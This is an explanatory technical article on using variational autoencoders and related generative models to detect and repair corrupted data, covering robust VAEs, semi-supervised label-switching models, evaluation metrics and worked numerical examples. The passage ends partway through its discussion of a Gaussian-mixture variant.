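# Training generative models on corrupted data with a small labelled set: detecting outliers and repairing them

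## The problem: much corrupted data and a few checked examples

Data cleaning means finding the faulty entries in a dataset and removing or correcting them. Much of this work is still manual, and nobody can check every entry in a large dataset. One line of research does most of the cleaning with a generative model, which learns the distribution of a dataset well enough to produce new examples from it. The model trains on the whole faulty dataset, a small part of which a person has checked. People then use it to find the remaining faults and to estimate what the faulty entries looked like before they were corrupted.

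Eduardo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Systematic Outliers by Learning Clean Subspaces in VAEs*, built a test case of this sort from Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 small grey-scale pictures of clothing and accessories. They used 54,000 pictures for training, each 28 pixels square. They damaged some by drawing a thin black or white line across them, and others by covering part of the picture with a square of six by six pixels. There were four lines and four squares, each always in the same place. In one version of the dataset 35% of the pictures were damaged, or about 18,900 in the training set. The model received labels for only 180 pictures, ten for each of the ten kinds of clothing and ten for each of the eight kinds of damage. That is one training picture in 300. (The paper's figure of 0.25% is a share of all 70,000.) Because the researchers had added the damage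 themselves, they knew the right answer for every picture, and the 180 labels stand in for what a person might manage by hand.

Write x̃ for a picture as it was before any damage, and x for the picture that sits in the dataset. A label y records which case applies:

x = x̃ if y = 1 (an inlier)

x = f(x̃) if y = 0 (an outlier)

Here f is the corruption process, which usually alters only some of the pixels. In a table, an item is a row and the cells correspond to pixels. Detection means recovering y for every item. Repair means producing an estimate x̂ close to x̃ for each item with y = 0. The process f need not have an inverse. For example, a black square erases 36 of the 784 pixels without leaving any trace of their original values, so a repair has to rely on the rest of the picture and on what other pictures look like.

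In practice, a detector gives each item x a score A(x), which is higher for more suspect items, and the user flags every item with A(x) ≥ γ, where γ is a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more outliers but raises more false alarms. A detector can also score single cells, such as pixels. A good cell score depends on the whole item, because a bright pixel is normal in a white shirt but odd in the middle of a black boot.

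By this definition, an item is an outlier if it has been corrupted, however common the corruption is. Eduardo (2022), in *Data Cleaning with Variational Autoencoders*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis that includes the work on clothing pictures, points out that many detection methods assume outliers are rare, and that corrupted items can be common and clean ones rare. For example, a strange handbag that appears once is still an inlier, and a diagonal line is still damage even if it appears in thousands of pictures.

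### Random and systematic errors

Random errors differ unpredictably from item to item, such as sensor noise, isolated black and white specks in an image, or a clerk occasionally ticking the wrong category. Systematic errors come from a nearly deterministic alteration that recurs, typically in the same cells, such as a watermark, a row of dead pixels in a camera, a missing reading that some software stores as 0, or a misspelling that one data-entry form repeats. The lines and squares on the clothing pictures are systematic errors.

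Eduardo's category of systematic errors excludes a blur that changes every pixel of an image and a transmission fault that overlays several video frames, even though both can be perfectly regular. His methods need part of each item to survive intact, because they use that part to work out the repair. They also deal only with outliers that someone could recognise by looking at the item alone, which excludes, for instance, a temperature reading that is odd only for the time of year.

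The two kinds of error affect a flexible model very differently because of how such a model trains.

### How a variational autoencoder works

A variational autoencoder (VAE; Kingma and Welling, 2014) describes each item x by a short list of latent variables z, which are unobserved numbers that the model infers. The plain VAE in the clothing experiment uses 15 of them to describe 784 pixels. The model assumes that each item arises in two steps. First, z is drawn from a standard normal distribution p(z). Then a neural network, the decoder, turns z into a distribution p(x | z), from which the item is drawn. For a grey-scale pixel, this is a normal distribution whose mean the decoder computes, and for a categorical cell it is a list of probabilities.

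Training should make the observed items probable. The probability of an item, p(x), is an average of p(x | z) over every possible z, and that average is too expensive to compute. So a second network, the encoder, looks at x and proposes a distribution q(z | x) over the values of z that could have produced it, again a normal distribution with a mean and a spread for each latent variable. Averaging under q and moving the logarithm inside the average (Jensen's inequality) gives a quantity that never exceeds log p(x), the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

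ELBO(x) = Σ_d E_q[ log p(x_d | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The sum runs over the cells or pixels d. The first term measures reconstruction quality, and is high when the decoder, given a z sampled from the encoder, assigns high probability to the input. A normally distributed pixel with standard deviation σ contributes minus its squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's proposal departs from the standard normal. For one latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and s = 1 for every picture, the penalty is zero and z carries no information. If it outputs μ = 2 and s = 0.1 for a picture, the penalty is about 3.8 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). Training adjusts both networks by gradient steps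 to raise the average ELBO, so the model keeps information about an item only where this improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. Practitioners often multiply the penalty by a coefficient that they raise during training, which helps keep the latent variables from going unused.

A trained VAE gives a score and a candidate repair in one pass. The encoder maps the item to a proposal, and the decoder turns the mean of that proposal into a reconstruction, which serves as the repair x̂. The item's score is its negative log-probability under that reconstruction, and each pixel's contribution is its cell score. The user can then replace the whole item with x̂ or overwrite only the pixels with high scores.

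An example with invented numbers shows how this is supposed to work. Let σ be 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and suppose the reconstruction of an untouched pixel is typically off by 0.05. Each such pixel adds 0.05² / 0.02 = 0.125 to the score, leaving out the constant, so a clean picture scores 784 × 0.125 = 98. Suppose a white line then crosses a dark shirt and covers 28 pixels whose true value is 0.2. A VAE that has learned to model only clean shirts reconstructs them at about 0.25. Each of the 28 pixels then adds 0.75² / 0.02, or about 28, and the picture scores roughly 880. The corruption is easy to detect, and the proposed repair of 0.25 is close to the true 0.2.

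But the VAE trains on the damaged pictures too, and the ELBO doesn't distinguish a line from a real feature such as a sleeve. If the damage is evenly spread, each of the eight patterns occurs in some 2,360 training pictures, against about 5,400 for each kind of clothing. The decoder can store each line pattern once, in its weights. The latent variables then need only encode which of the eight patterns is present, if any, which takes at most ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, per picture. On the numbers above, reconstruction improves by nearly 800 nats for every picture with a line, so training strongly favours learning the line. Once the model reconstructs the line at 0.97, the damaged picture scores about 96, slightly below the clean one, and the supposed repair still contains the line.

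Random errors are harder to encode than systematic ones. To reproduce unrelated noise on 28 pixels, the latent variables would have to carry 28 unrelated values, and the next noisy picture would need 28 others. A large enough network can still memorise random errors, so they also need some defence, but moderate measures help a lot. *Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model that overfits tables of numbers and categories treats bad cells as part of the clean distribution, fails to detect them, and proposes repairs that lean towards the bad values. More corruption makes this worse for both kinds of error, because fitting the corrupted data then raises the average ELBO more.

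The score can also miss data unlike the training set. Eduardo cites 2018 work by Nalisnick and colleagues in which generative models gave high probability to images from quite different datasets, apparently because the models responded more to low-level image statistics than to content. So while a low probability under the model is decent evidence that an example is corrupted, a high probability is weaker evidence that it is clean.

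### What a person can supply

If we cannot tell from the data alone whether a recurring pattern is damage or content, somebody has to provide that information. The easiest way is to check a small subset of the data, called a trusted set. This set can contain clean items, corrupted items, or both.

The labelled examples in the clothing experiment include both clean and corrupted items, the two groups the model has to tell apart. Eduardo and colleagues ask for at least a few examples of every type of systematic error, so the labelling effort grows with the variety of the data. Ten labels for each of 18 categories, eight of which are kinds of damage, makes 180, and a ninth kind of damage would need ten more. The requirement also assumes that the person labelling already knows what the errors look like.

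If the trusted set contains only clean items, nobody has to find or name the errors. But a small set will miss much of the variety in clean data, and a model that relies on it too heavily will treat valid items unlike those in the set as suspect. A trusted set of only corrupted items is natural when people report faults as they come across them and nobody certifies the rest. It shows what the corruption looks like, but the model must infer the clean distribution from the unlabelled data, which also contains corrupted items.

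In all three cases, a label is one bit that records whether an item is damaged, but not where the damage is or what values lie underneath. Labelling is quick because the person doesn't have to repair anything. However, this leaves no pairs of damaged and restored items to train a network on, so a model has to learn repair by comparing different items.

Database researchers have long asked people for more than labels. HoloClean, which Rekatsinas and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines logic rules with dictionaries and column statistics in a probabilistic model that proposes values for faulty cells. With PClean, which Lew and colleagues introduced in 2021, the user writes a short program in a purpose-built language to describe how clean records arise. Such knowledge is more precise than a label. A rule that each postcode belongs to one city catches every violation, and the user can see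 why the system flagged a row. But if two rows share a postcode and one lists Edinburgh and the other Glasgow, the rule alone is not enough to tell whether a city or a postcode is wrong. Someone must also write the rules, which takes expertise, or use software to derive them from a clean master copy, which most practitioners do not have, as Eduardo notes. The effort may be worth it for a table with well-understood columns, but it is hard to imagine a rule that defines a shoe in a picture.

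### Measuring detection and repair

The usual measure of outlier detection in this work is average precision, or AVPR. To compute it, we sort the items from most to least suspect, find the share of outliers among the items down to and including each true outlier, and average these shares. For example, if there are two outliers among five items and the score ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and AVPR is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1.

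AVPR values at different corruption levels are not directly comparable, because a random ranking has an expected AVPR close to the corruption level. An AVPR of 0.5 is barely better than chance when 45% of items are corrupted, but more than three times chance when 15% are. It is therefore doubtful that AVPR is insensitive to the balance between inliers and outliers, which is the reason Eduardo and colleagues give for preferring it in their 2022 paper.

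For repair the measure is the standardised mean squared error, SMSE. Eduardo and colleagues defined it in 2020, and the thesis repeats the definition, for each column d of a table as

SMSE_d = Σ (x̃ − x̂)² / Σ (x̃ − x̄)²

where both sums run over the corrupted cells of the column and x̄ is the column's mean. Take three corrupted cells whose true values were 2, 4 and 6, in a column with mean 4. The denominator is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Repairs of 3, 4 and 5 have a squared error of 2, which gives an SMSE of 0.25. Filling in the mean everywhere gives exactly 1. A value of 1 therefore means that the repair did no better than writing the column average into every bad cell, and values above 1 are worse than that: repairs of 6, 4 and 2 score 4. The denominator can also be tiny. Under this formula a pixel that is black in almost every clean picture turns a small absolute error into a large SMSE.

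For categories and black-or-white pixels, the same papers report the Brier score under the name SMSE. It is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. If the true category is red and the model gives red 0.7 and blue 0.3, the score is ½(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09. An even guess between two categories scores 0.25, and a score of 1 means complete confidence in a wrong answer, not an error equal to that of predicting the column mean, as it does for numeric columns.

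The 2022 paper computes the error on images twice, once over the pixels that the corruption altered and once over those it left alone. The second error, called distortion, is measured because a VAE redraws the whole image and can blur an undamaged sleeve while removing a line that the corruption added. Both errors require the clean version x̃, which a user with a real corrupted dataset does not have. This is the main reason experiments in the field begin with clean data and damage it on purpose.

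Research on image generation uses a different measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, researchers pass generated and real images through a network trained to classify photographs, then take the mean and covariance of the network's internal features for each set. FID is the squared distance between the means plus a term for the difference between the covariances, so it is 0 when the means and covariances match. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². If the generated images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the real ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

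FID compares sets of images, so it doesn't measure whether a repair restored a particular shirt's original collar. A model could score well by producing varied, realistic clean shirts and still repair none correctly. The real images in the comparison also have to be clean, since otherwise a model gets a better score for reproducing the watermark.

### Removing the outliers or repairing them

Sometimes a project only needs to detect outliers, not repair them. If the cleaned data will be used to train another model, Eduardo recommends first checking whether dropping the flagged items is enough. It often is when the dataset is very large and the share of outliers is small. Removal is the only choice when an item can't be restored, either because it never had a clean version (a dog in a collection of cat pictures) or because the corruption left too little of it.

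The case for repair gets stronger as the corruption level rises and the dataset shrinks. Dropping the 35% of clothing pictures that are damaged would leave 35,100, enough for many purposes, but losing 35% of a few hundred medical scans would do more harm. The case is also stronger when the damage is concentrated in a rare category. If one camera with a dead row of pixels took most of the pictures of a rare product, removing them would leave few examples of that product, and a model trained on the rest would be poor at recognising it. Bank transactions and health records usually have to be kept even when they are corrupted. When several later uses are planned, nobody can test in advance how the missing items will affect each one.

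Deployed models also have to make predictions about damaged items. A system can withhold a prediction if it can detect that the prediction is uncertain, but some models give confident wrong answers on damaged inputs. For those models, repairing the input first may be better.

Removing outliers, however, has the same difficulty with systematic errors, because it depends on the same scores. If a model has learnt the diagonal line as a normal feature of clothing, the pictures with the line stay in the dataset, and the model is likely to discard unusual clean pictures instead.

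## Training without labels: giving suspect values less weight

Plain VAE training gives every value the same weight, so the model also learns from the corrupted values it is later used to detect. Several methods reduce the influence of suspect values during training, without labels. They identify suspect values by how badly the model predicts them, so they work well against random errors but fail against systematic ones, which the model can learn to predict.

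In a table, it makes sense to give less weight to individual suspect cells rather than whole rows. If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^d. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026), a review of statistical methods for this problem, calculates that with 5% of cells corrupted, 51% of rows contain a bad cell if the table has 14 columns, and 97% do if it has 70. Discarding those rows would throw away most of the table, although 95% of its values are fine.

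### A gate on every cell

The robust variational autoencoder (RVAE), which Eduardo and colleagues introduced in 2020, models each cell with two components. The clean component is the ordinary decoder distribution p(x_d | z). The outlier component p₀(x_d) does not depend on the latent variables and is the same for every row. Numeric columns are first rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their outlier component is a broad normal distribution centred on 0. For a column with C categories, the outlier component gives each category a probability of 1/C.

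A gate w_d decides which component generates the cell: the clean one if w_d = 1, the outlier one if w_d = 0. Before seeing the data, the model assumes that each gate is 1 with probability α, a number that the user sets as a rough guess at the share of clean cells. Nobody observes the gates, so the model infers for every cell a probability π_d that its gate is 1. The ELBO for one row becomes

ELBO(x) = Σ_d { π_d E_q[ ln p(x_d | z) ] + (1 − π_d) ln p₀(x_d) } − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − Σ_d KL( π_d ‖ α )

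The last term, which is new, equals π_d ln(π_d / α) + (1 − π_d) ln((1 − π_d) / (1 − α)) for each cell. It stops the model from assigning everything to the outlier component. With α = 0.9, the penalty for a cell judged certainly corrupted (π_d = 0) is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

Training alternates between the gates and the networks. While the networks stay fixed, the best π_d has an exact formula. Setting the derivative of the ELBO with respect to π_d to zero gives

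r_d + ln(α / (1 − α)) − ln(π_d / (1 − π_d)) = 0, where r_d = E_q[ ln p(x_d | z) − ln p₀(x_d) ]

and solving for π_d gives

π_d = sigmoid( r_d + ln(α / (1 − α)) ), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

r_d is the logarithm of a ratio. It is positive when the clean component gives the value a higher probability than the outlier component does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Eduardo and colleagues put the turning point at r = 1, which is correct for the ratio, but for its logarithm it is 0.

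The gates then stay fixed while both networks take a gradient step. Each cell's contribution to the decoder's gradient is multiplied by π_d, so a cell with π_d near 0 has almost no effect on what the decoder learns. The researchers also tried a version in which another network predicts π_d from the row. It gave worse repairs on every table and matched the exact formula in detection on only one table. A likely reason is that there are too few outliers to train such a network.

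In this example, the clean component has standard deviation 0.5, the outlier component has standard deviation 2, and α = 0.9, so ln(α / (1 − α)) = 2.2. For simplicity, the decoder's prediction doesn't vary with the sampled z.

| Value in the cell | Decoder's prediction | r | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0 | −15.5 | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.99 |

In a plain VAE, the pull of a value on the decoder's predicted mean is its error divided by the variance. In the first two rows, this is 2 for the value 0.5 and 12 for the value 3, so the corrupted cell pulls six times as hard as the clean one. Multiplying by π reduces the pulls to 1.9 and 0.00002. π is one half at values of about ±1.4.

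### Why a recurring error gets through

The last row of the table shows a decoder that has learned to predict the error. The value 3 gets a π of 0.99, higher than the 0.97 for a clean 0 that the decoder predicts exactly, because the outlier component is centred on 0 and gives little probability to 3. The cell's score falls to almost nothing, and the proposed repair is also 3, which leaves the error in place.

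The decoder can learn to reproduce a systematic error because the clean component is still wide when training begins, so the error's weight does not start near zero. If the component's standard deviation starts at 1, a value of 3 gets a π of 0.38 when the prediction is 0, so it still has a substantial influence on the decoder. With a random error, other rows with similar content hold ordinary values in that cell. The prediction stays close to those, the clean component narrows, and π for the stray 3 drops towards zero. With a systematic error, the latent variables can record which rows have it using little information, as they do for the lines on the clothing pictures. The decoder then moves its prediction towards 3 for those rows, which raises their π and gives the error more influence at the next step.

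Eduardo and colleagues add to the problem by rescaling the columns after the corruption, because a common error enlarges the standard deviation that they divide by. A value that fills a share p of a column can lie at most √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations from the column's mean. That limit is 3 when the error fills 10% of the column, and only 1.36 when it fills 35%. With a starting standard deviation of 1 and a prediction of 0, a value of 1.36 gets a π of 0.90, so the gate would treat such an error as clean from the first step.

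### Scores and repairs

The plain VAE scores a row by summing the negative log-probabilities of its cells. This score is unreliable when a table mixes numbers and categories, because a numeric cell has a probability density, which can exceed 1, while a category has a probability, which cannot. Columns that are hard to predict also inflate the score. If a column has 20 equally likely categories and the rest of the row doesn't help predict the right one, every value in it, even a correct one, adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the row's score.

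RVAE instead scores a cell by −ln π_d and a row by the sum of its cell scores. If we treat the gates as independent, the row score is the negative logarithm of the probability that all the cells are clean. In the 20-category column, the two components give the same probability, so r is 0 and π equals α. With α = 0.9, the cell adds only about 0.1 to the row score.

The model repairs a cell as a plain VAE does, replacing its value with the clean component's mean for numerical data or its most probable category otherwise. However, the encoder still reads the corrupted value, which can distort the latent variables and therefore the repair. To address this, Eduardo and colleagues tested a method that first estimates π for every cell, sets the suspect cells to 0, and then passes the row through the model five times while keeping the trusted cells fixed. This improved repairs mainly when few cells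 were corrupted, and made little difference at higher levels of corruption.

### Tests on four tables

The researchers tested RVAE on four public tables: one on wines (6,497 rows), the census table Adult (32,561), one on credit defaults (30,000) and one on letter recognition (20,000), whose columns are all categorical. They chose 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the rows at random and altered a random 20% of the cells in each chosen row, so between 0.2% and 10% of all cells were corrupted. In the altered cells, they added Gaussian noise to numbers, with a standard deviation five times the column's, and replaced each category with a different one drawn at random.

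Most of these numeric errors are easy to see. Noise of that strength moves a value by more than three column standard deviations about 55% of the time, and by less than one only 16% of the time. A score based only on each column's own distribution therefore did well on the numeric columns, but it did poorly on categories. Errors are harder to see when the value looks normal for its column. In Hubert and colleagues' example from a table of car data, the listed width of a Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable among cars in general and looks too small only next to its top speed and acceleration.

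The other rivals included:

- a plain VAE with weight decay, a penalty on large network weights (a strongly regularised VAE later served as a label-free baseline for systematic errors too);
- a robust deep autoencoder, described below;
- a set of conditional predictors, which are separate networks that each predict one column from all the others and take much longer to train.

RVAE matched the conditional predictors at finding corrupted cells and beat the other methods. It also matched the conditional predictors at finding corrupted rows at the higher corruption levels. RVAE gave the best repairs on average at every corruption level, and its lead was largest when few cells were corrupted. This advantage came from numeric columns, and RVAE was slightly behind on categorical ones. The conditional predictors repaired the Adult table equally well and the letter table slightly better.

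The comparison was harder for RVAE than these results suggest, because the researchers tuned nearly all its rivals on a validation set, 10% of each table, in which they knew every corrupted cell. For Adult that is about 3,256 fully checked rows, far more than the 180 labelled pictures in the clothing experiment. RVAE did not use the validation set and kept α = 0.95 and an outlier standard deviation of 2 on every table. Someone without labels could not have found the rivals' best settings. The plain VAE's best weight decay, for example, ranged from 0.1 on the letter table to 10 on the wine and credit tables, and without tuning both the plain VAE and the conditional predictors did markedly worse.

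The evidence that RVAE differs from the methods closest to it is stronger for repair than for detection. Over five random corruptions of each table, the average p-value for repair was 0.013 against the plain VAE and 0.025 against the conditional predictors. For cell detection, the averages were 0.070 and 0.121. These are only a rough guide, because an average of p-values across tables and corruption levels is not a p-value.

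RVAE was also fairly insensitive to α. Eduardo and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. Detection was generally better with larger values but got slightly worse near 1, and repair got worse only near the two extremes. This is because raising α from 0.2 to 0.99 moves the term ln(α / (1 − α)) in the formula for π from −1.4 to 4.6, which can change the verdict on a borderline cell but not on one with an r of −15.5. Between 90% and 99.8% of the cells in these tests were clean, so the default of 0.95 was always close to the true proportion. The experiments did not test the method with 30% or 40% of the cells bad.

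### Other ways to limit the pull of bad values

Zhou and Paffenroth introduced the robust deep autoencoder in 2017. It splits the data X into R + S, where R is the reconstruction from an autoencoder (a network like a VAE but without the probability distributions) and S is a table of errors in which most entries should be zero. Training alternates between fitting the autoencoder to X − S and setting S to the part of each residual that exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the autoencoder reconstructs a corrupted 3 as 0.2. The residual is 2.8, so S takes 1.8 of it, and the autoencoder's next target for that cell is 1.2 instead of 3. The bad value still affects training, but the error at that cell is now 1, the threshold, instead of 2.8.

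The penalty that sets the threshold is the weak point. When Eduardo and colleagues tuned it on labelled data, the best value was ten times larger for the credit and letter tables than for the other two. More rounds of alternation eventually made the results worse.

A VAE can produce a similar split without a separate table of errors. *Green Generative Modeling* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) lets the decoder assign every cell of every item its own variance. The best variance for a cell is then its squared error, and substituting this into the ELBO changes the penalty on an error e from e² to ln e², apart from constants. The squared penalty is 100 times as large for an error of 5 as for an error of 0.5, but the logarithmic penalty is only 4.6 higher. The model can therefore leave a few large errors if it fits everything else closely. The paper shows that, for a decoder with a linear mean,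 a bound on this objective matches a known form of robust principal component analysis, the linear method that the robust deep autoencoder extends.

Robust divergences change the training objective. Akrami and colleagues (2019) used one for the decoder of a VAE. For a numeric cell with a fixed spread, a common version multiplies the usual gradient by p(x_d | z)^β, where β is a small positive number. With β = 0.1 and the clean component from the earlier example, the value 0.5 gets a weight of 0.93 and the value 3 a weight of 0.16. This weight resembles RVAE's π, but it depends on the units of the column, and the right β varies between datasets. Eduardo and colleagues object that β is hard to tune without labels and that it is unclear how to extend the method to categories.

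Lai, Zou and Lerman (2023), in *Robust Variational Autoencoding with Wasserstein Penalty for Novelty Detection*, separate inliers from outliers in the latent variables. Their encoder produces two normal distributions for each item, one for inliers with a weight of 5/6 and one for outliers with a weight of 1/6. They assume that inliers vary in fewer ways than outliers, so the inlier distribution has a low-rank covariance built from only half of the latent directions. To score a new item, the model decodes samples from the inlier distribution alone and measures how similar they are to the item.

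They also replaced the Kullback–Leibler penalty with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In a simplified setting, they proved that this protects the inliers. For example, suppose the inliers and outliers each have the same spread as the standard normal prior, and their centres lie 3 apart. The Kullback–Leibler penalty grows with the square of a centre's distance from 0, so it is lowest with the inliers centred at −0.5 and the outliers at 2.5. The Wasserstein penalty grows with the distance itself, and is lowest with the inliers centred at 0 and the outliers at 3. The two penalties differ in the same way as a mean, which one extreme value can shift, and a median.

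Lai and colleagues tested outlier ratios from 10% to 50%, while the earlier studies they cite stopped at 5% or 10%. According to *Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the method performed best on network traffic, chest X-rays and photographs, and came a close second on news articles. Each dataset had between 100 and 6,000 training inliers. But the outliers were items from other classes, such as photographs of a different kind of object, so there was nothing to repair. They were also varied, which suits the method's main assumption. A watermark identical in every image adds hardly any variation, so the low-rank inlier distribution could represent it as easily as clean content.

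### Label-free methods from 2025 and 2026

*RDDPM* (Moradi and Paynabar, 2025) applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In training, a network receives a clean image mixed with Gaussian noise and has to predict the noise. The standard loss is the squared error of that prediction, so this is a regression problem, and statisticians have long had robust alternatives to squared error. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a limit δ and linear beyond it. With δ = 0.2, an error of 2 produces a gradient of 0.2 instead of 2. Least trimmed squares drops the worst-fitted items from each batch, but the user has to guess the corruption level to set the share of items to keep. The Huber loss doesn't require this guess, but it only limits the effect of each bad item, and the effects of many bad items still add up.

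The trained model finds defects by adding moderate noise to an image, removing it, and comparing the result with the original pixel by pixel. Moradi and Paynabar tested this on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials with real defects. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. When about 19% of the training images were defective, the Huber version raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78 for kinds of defect present in training and from 0.69 to 0.71 for other kinds.

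Separate tests on pictures of carpet and of a metal grid showed larger gains over two other diffusion methods. At a corruption level of 20%, AUROC on the grid was 0.64 against 0.56 for the better rival. On carpet, the scores were 0.57 and 0.49, both close to chance. The training corruption was a random error, bright blocks placed at random, while the test images had real defects that the model had never seen. The method also scored higher than both rivals when the training data contained no corruption, so part of its advantage does not come from resisting outliers.

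Another option is to remove suspect items and train again. *VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) trains a VAE on historical measurements from an industrial process, runs several standard outlier detectors on the latent variables, removes every item that any of them flags, and continues training on the rest. The user caps the share of items that the detectors may remove in one round. The method also looks for a point in time when the measurements shift and removes everything after it, which assumes that the record starts clean. In the simulations, Martinez shifted 1% to 20% of 500 observations. The table gives the average F1 over ten settings with brief shifts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are outliers) and recall (the share of outliers flagged).

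| Method | F1 at 1–5% corrupted | F1 at 10–20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| VSCOUT | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Isolation forest | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The plain VAE starts ahead but does much worse as the corruption level rises, which retraining should prevent. The isolation forest, an older method that uses no neural network and scores items by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, beats VSCOUT at the higher levels. Judging by its error rates, it flagged about a tenth of the items in both ranges. That is far too many when 3% are corrupted and about right when 10% are, so much of the change in its F1 reflects how closely this fixed share matched the share of corrupted items.

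Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, proposed a method that needs no estimate of the corruption level. They train an autoencoder for only ten passes over the data and record after each pass how similar every item is to its reconstruction. An inlier's similarity might go 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, so its changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.08. An outlier's might go 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, and its changes have a standard deviation of 0.33. An isolation forest then flags items using this standard deviation alone, and the researchers delete them. Across ten datasets, this cleaning kept at least 90% of the inliers and raised the F1 of detectors trained on the remaining data by 11.2% on average.

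The method began to struggle when more than about 23% of the items were corrupted. It also flagged items in data with no corruption, and the researchers suggest that a person may need to check these. In *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets*, Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) leave this check to the analyst from the start. They use a VAE on records of people's choices, where a poorly reconstructed record may contain a mistake or come from someone who behaves unusually.

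A method that doesn't need to be told the corruption level can still depend on outliers being a minority. Hubert and colleagues cite a 1991 proof that if more than half the values are bad, they can move any estimate of a distribution's centre arbitrarily far, provided the estimate shifts along with the data. Their review also describes cellMCD, a statistical method that gives every cell a weight of either 0 or 1. The user sets the minimum share of cells it must keep in each column, which can't be below half and is three quarters by default.

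Discarding suspect data can fail suddenly when the same error keeps recurring. *RoseCDL* (2025) describes a method that learns recurring patterns in a signal and discards badly fitted stretches during training. In one test, the signal contained the letters R, O, S and E as common patterns and Z as the outlier, and the researchers varied how often Z appeared. Without discarding, the learned letters got gradually worse as Z became more frequent. With discarding, they stayed clean for longer, but recovery broke down more sharply once Z was too common to discard.

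## Using a few labels: separate latent variables for clean content and for errors

A semi-supervised VAE trains on the unlabelled data together with a small trusted set, whose items are labelled clean or corrupted, to extend that distinction to the rest of the data. It treats the label as an additional latent variable, or ties a latent variable to it. To repair an item, the user encodes it, changes that variable from corrupted to clean, and decodes the result.

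Researchers built the first models of this kind to classify images or to edit them, for example by adding a smile to a face. In 2022 Eduardo and colleagues adapted three of them to repair corrupted data, to compare with a new model of their own.

### Switching a yes-or-no label

*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) introduced a model called M2, which generates each item from a label y and a separate list z of continuous latent variables. For handwritten digits, y is the digit and z represents the handwriting style. In data cleaning, y is 1 for an inlier and 0 for an outlier.

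For a labelled item, the ELBO is that of an ordinary VAE whose encoder and decoder also receive y, plus the constant ln p(y). For an unlabelled item, a third network, the classifier q(y | x), gives each label a probability, and the bound becomes

U(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) ELBO(x, y) + H( q(y | x) )

where H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is largest when the two labels are equally probable. The model therefore reconstructs every unlabelled picture twice, once with each label, and training moves the classifier towards the label with the better bound. Nothing in this formula connects y = 0 with damage. If a bit that separates shoes from shirts improves the reconstructions more, the unlabelled pictures push y towards that meaning.

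The labelled items have to prevent this, but their bound doesn't include the classifier, so they would not train the classifier without an extra term. Kingma and colleagues added a classification loss on the labelled items, with a weight of 0.1 times the number of items. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) argues that M2's accuracy still suffers from an imbalance between modelling the data and predicting the label.

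Write μ(x, y) for the encoder's mean and m(z, y) for the picture that the decoder outputs. The repair of an outlier is then

x̂ = m( μ(x, 0), 1 )

To repair a picture, the model encodes it as damaged and decodes it as clean. Eduardo and colleagues tested this rule on the conditional VAE (CVAE), which is M2 with a label for every training item, because they expected it to repair at least as well as M2. Training it on the clothing pictures takes 54,000 labels, so someone must already have identified the outliers in the training set by hand. They also had to narrow the prior on z from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.5, because the CVAE otherwise overfitted the errors.

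The one-bit label y cannot record which of the eight lines and squares is present, so z has to carry that information along with the clothing. Training always decodes a picture with the label used to encode it, so it never decodes a damaged boot's z with y = 1. It also couldn't compare the result with the clean boot, because the data contains no pairs of damaged and clean versions of the same picture. Whether switching y to 1 removes the line therefore depends on how the decoder treats a combination of z and y that never occurred in training.

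Kinds of error that nobody labelled are a further danger. In *Semi-Unsupervised Learning*, Willetts, Roberts and Holmes (2019) trained an M2-type model on Fashion-MNIST with about 1,000 labels for each of five kinds of clothing, then added unlabelled pictures of the other five kinds to the training data. Accuracy on the labelled kinds fell only from 90.1% to 89.8%, but for some values of z the decoder now drew the unlabelled kinds, whatever the value of y. Similarly, a ninth kind of damage without labels could be encoded in z and remain after the switch, and accuracy on the trusted set would not reveal it.

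### A narrower prior for clean items

With few labels, M2's classifier also tends to give almost everything the same label. Willetts and colleagues instead used a Gaussian mixture, in which the label determines the distribution of z and the decoder receives only z. In Eduardo and colleagues' version, VAEGMM, both distributions are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for inliers and 5 for outliers on the clothing pictures. They first tried learning these distributions during training, as Willetts and colleagues had suggested, but fixing them worked much better, especially for detection with small trusted sets.

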